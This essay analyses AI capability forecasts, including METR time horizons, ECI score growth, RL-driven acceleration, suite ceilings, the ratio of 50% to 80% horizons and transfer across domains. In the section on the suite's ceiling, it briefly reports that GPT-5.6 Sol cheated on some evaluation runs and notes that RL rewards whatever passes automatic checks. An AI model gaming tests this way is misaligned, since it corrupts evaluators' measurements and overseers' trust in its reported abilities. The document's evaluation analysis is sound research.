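An analysis by Epoch AI of models up to December 2025 estimates that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, and that of METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The October date fits the release of o1-preview in September, but the April date is too early. Non-reasoning models had already raised the best ECI score from 127 to 132 by late May 2024, so at least part of the acceleration in ECI had another cause, unless the estimated date is off by several months.

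The sizes differ a great deal when converted to compute. Growth that is 40% faster shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months and leaves a factor of about 3 a year to explain, while a line twice as steep leaves a factor of 14.

The jump and the steeper slope lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the horizon of one hypothetical model series jumps 2.8-fold once, as with k = 10, and then keeps doubling every seven months. Another series starts from the same point and has no jump, but its horizon doubles every four months. The series with the jump stays ahead for almost 14 months. After three years, however, its horizon has grown 99-fold and the other's 512-fold. Early data from the reasoning period are therefore weak evidence about which kind of change has taken place.

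Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope, which goes against the simplest version of the method, in which RL shifts models once along an unchanged trend. But the catch-up argument predicts a third pattern, in which the trend is steep only until RL compute can no longer grow faster than the budget. The test could not have supported that pattern, because none of the eight curves could speed up and then slow down.

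The flat stretch in task difficulty may also explain part of the break in METR's series. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December. The frontier crossed the flat stretch in the same months that growth seemed to speed up. The flat stretch cannot explain the acceleration in the ECI or in mathematics, because those measures do not depend on how long tasks take humans.

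### Did growth slow in 2026?

On the catch-up argument, growth was due to slow in 2026 or 2027, with the doubling time lengthening from four months to nearly seven.

The horizons measured in early 2026 were longer than the earlier trend implied. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Continuing the 2019–2025 trend would have given a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The old trend implied about 6.5 hours for February, which is within METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (the lower bound is 5.3 hours), so that measurement alone is not enough to reject the trend. Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours by May makes the trend harder to defend.

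After that, the suite has too few hard tasks for the horizons to be informative, so the comparison has to use the ECI. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166. Thirteen months earlier, GPT-5 scored 150, so the best score rose by about 15 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

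Comparing the observed rate with the slowdown forecast requires converting ECI points into doublings. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a gain of about five ECI points. By this rule, a seven-month doubling time corresponds to 8.6 points a year and a four-month doubling time to 15. The observed rate matches the faster pace. The rule may not hold for newer models, and it would be circular to convert ECI scores into horizons and count them as measurements. However, a return to the old pace should have been visible in the index itself.

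The expected slowdown had not appeared by September 2026. It could still come in 2027, and Whitfill and colleagues' projection of slower compute growth in about 2028 can't be tested yet.

The argument about RL could still be correct if something else, such as pre-training, made up the difference. Horizons without a chain of thought depend little on RL, and they rose sharply in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The earlier study of such horizons gave median dates of 2028 for passing 7 minutes and the end of the decade for passing 30. The Astra estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the suite, but AISI obtained a similar figure of 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

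AI assistance in research is another possible explanation. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed from October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause, and concluded that new staff, data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's visible gain to catching up with the leaders. The ECI gives this last point some support, because the best score across all companies rose only slightly faster than before. At double the earlier pace, it would have gained about 28 points a year.

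### The ceiling of the suite

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate its horizon. TH1 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR raised the number of such tasks to 31 in TH1.1, which reduced the ratio to 2.3 for Opus 4.5, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 was 5.5. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, so measurements of long horizons also depend on estimates of how long people would need.

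Errors in human task times affect the level of a horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people raises or lowers horizons by a factor of 2.3, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time would also change if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which cannot be checked with the public data. METR would then have recorded those tasks as shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

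Cheating also makes measured horizons uncertain. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. That range spans 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. RL rewards whatever passes the automatic check, so this uncertainty may well grow with the amount of RL.

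Longer tasks would let the suite measure longer horizons, but they would not fully solve the problem of checking a forecast of month-long horizons. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Reasonable people could extend the suite in different ways and get quite different trends.

Undisclosed compute limits how well a forecast can be checked, even when the horizon is measured accurately. A measured horizon tests only the product of all the factors in the forecast, so an overestimate of k can hide an underestimate of A.

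### The gap between 50% and 80%

Under Ord's original assumption of constant risk, the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon.

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists TH1 values of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 5.5, and 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3, a ratio of 4.6. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. Its 50% horizon was a record, well above that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released days earlier, but its 80% horizon was shorter than that model's 32 minutes.

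If the accumulated risk of failure grows with time t as t^m, each of these ratios equals 3.1^(1/m). A ratio of 5 implies an m of 0.70 and a ratio of 10.7 an m of 0.48, so the risk per minute would fall as a task goes on, and fall faster for Opus 4.5. As Zhao has argued, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. If m did differ that much between models, however, the elasticity would differ too, and a fit to older models would not apply to newer ones.

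Much of the widening may be noise. Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour tasks, and no curve that falls with task length can fit that pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compares METR's method, which fits a separate steepness for each model's curve, with one that uses the same steepness for all models. The shared steepness predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also makes the ratio of the two horizons the same for every model.

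The uneven difficulty of the tasks may also contribute. Once a model can reliably do tasks of a few minutes, its 80% horizon should rise quickly to about 30 minutes and then more slowly, because difficulty starts increasing again at that length. The 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 all lie between 20 and 32 minutes. Reliability may have kept improving even while the horizon stalled at that level. According to Naam, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours by early 2026.

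A forecaster should still avoid dividing a 50% forecast by a fixed 5 to get the 80% horizon. If the true ratio is 11, the 80% date comes 1.1 doublings later, which is nearly eight months if horizons double every seven months.

### Software and other work

Since METR's tasks resemble those developers use for RL, horizons could rise because the models have practiced on similar work. If that were the whole explanation, horizons in other domains should have risen more slowly.

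METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, with a method that can work from less detailed results. The horizons differed enormously between domains, but METR describes their growth as similarly exponential. This counts against the idea that horizons grow only where RL has targeted them. However, the evidence is from July 2025, when RL on software was at an earlier stage, and METR says that much of the data is less robust than in its main study. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

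RL's effect can differ even between domains where answers are easy to check. Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI and 164 on the software part. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software, although its overall score is lower than Astra's. A forecaster who used the overall index to predict software horizons would rank the two models in the wrong order.

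OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rare series of success rates on real work. Between March and October 2026, the company's agents went from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these rates, with the two groups treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough horizon for each month.

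| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values lie far outside the two groups of tasks, so they are much less certain. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer.

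The growth rate is uncertain because OpenAI's researchers may have given models different tasks as the models improved. If they gave agents easy tasks in March and harder ones by October, the true improvement was faster than measured. Success also depends on the type of work, not just its length. In one breakdown, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running models.

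Tests at Epoch AI also found a gap between index scores and performance on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.
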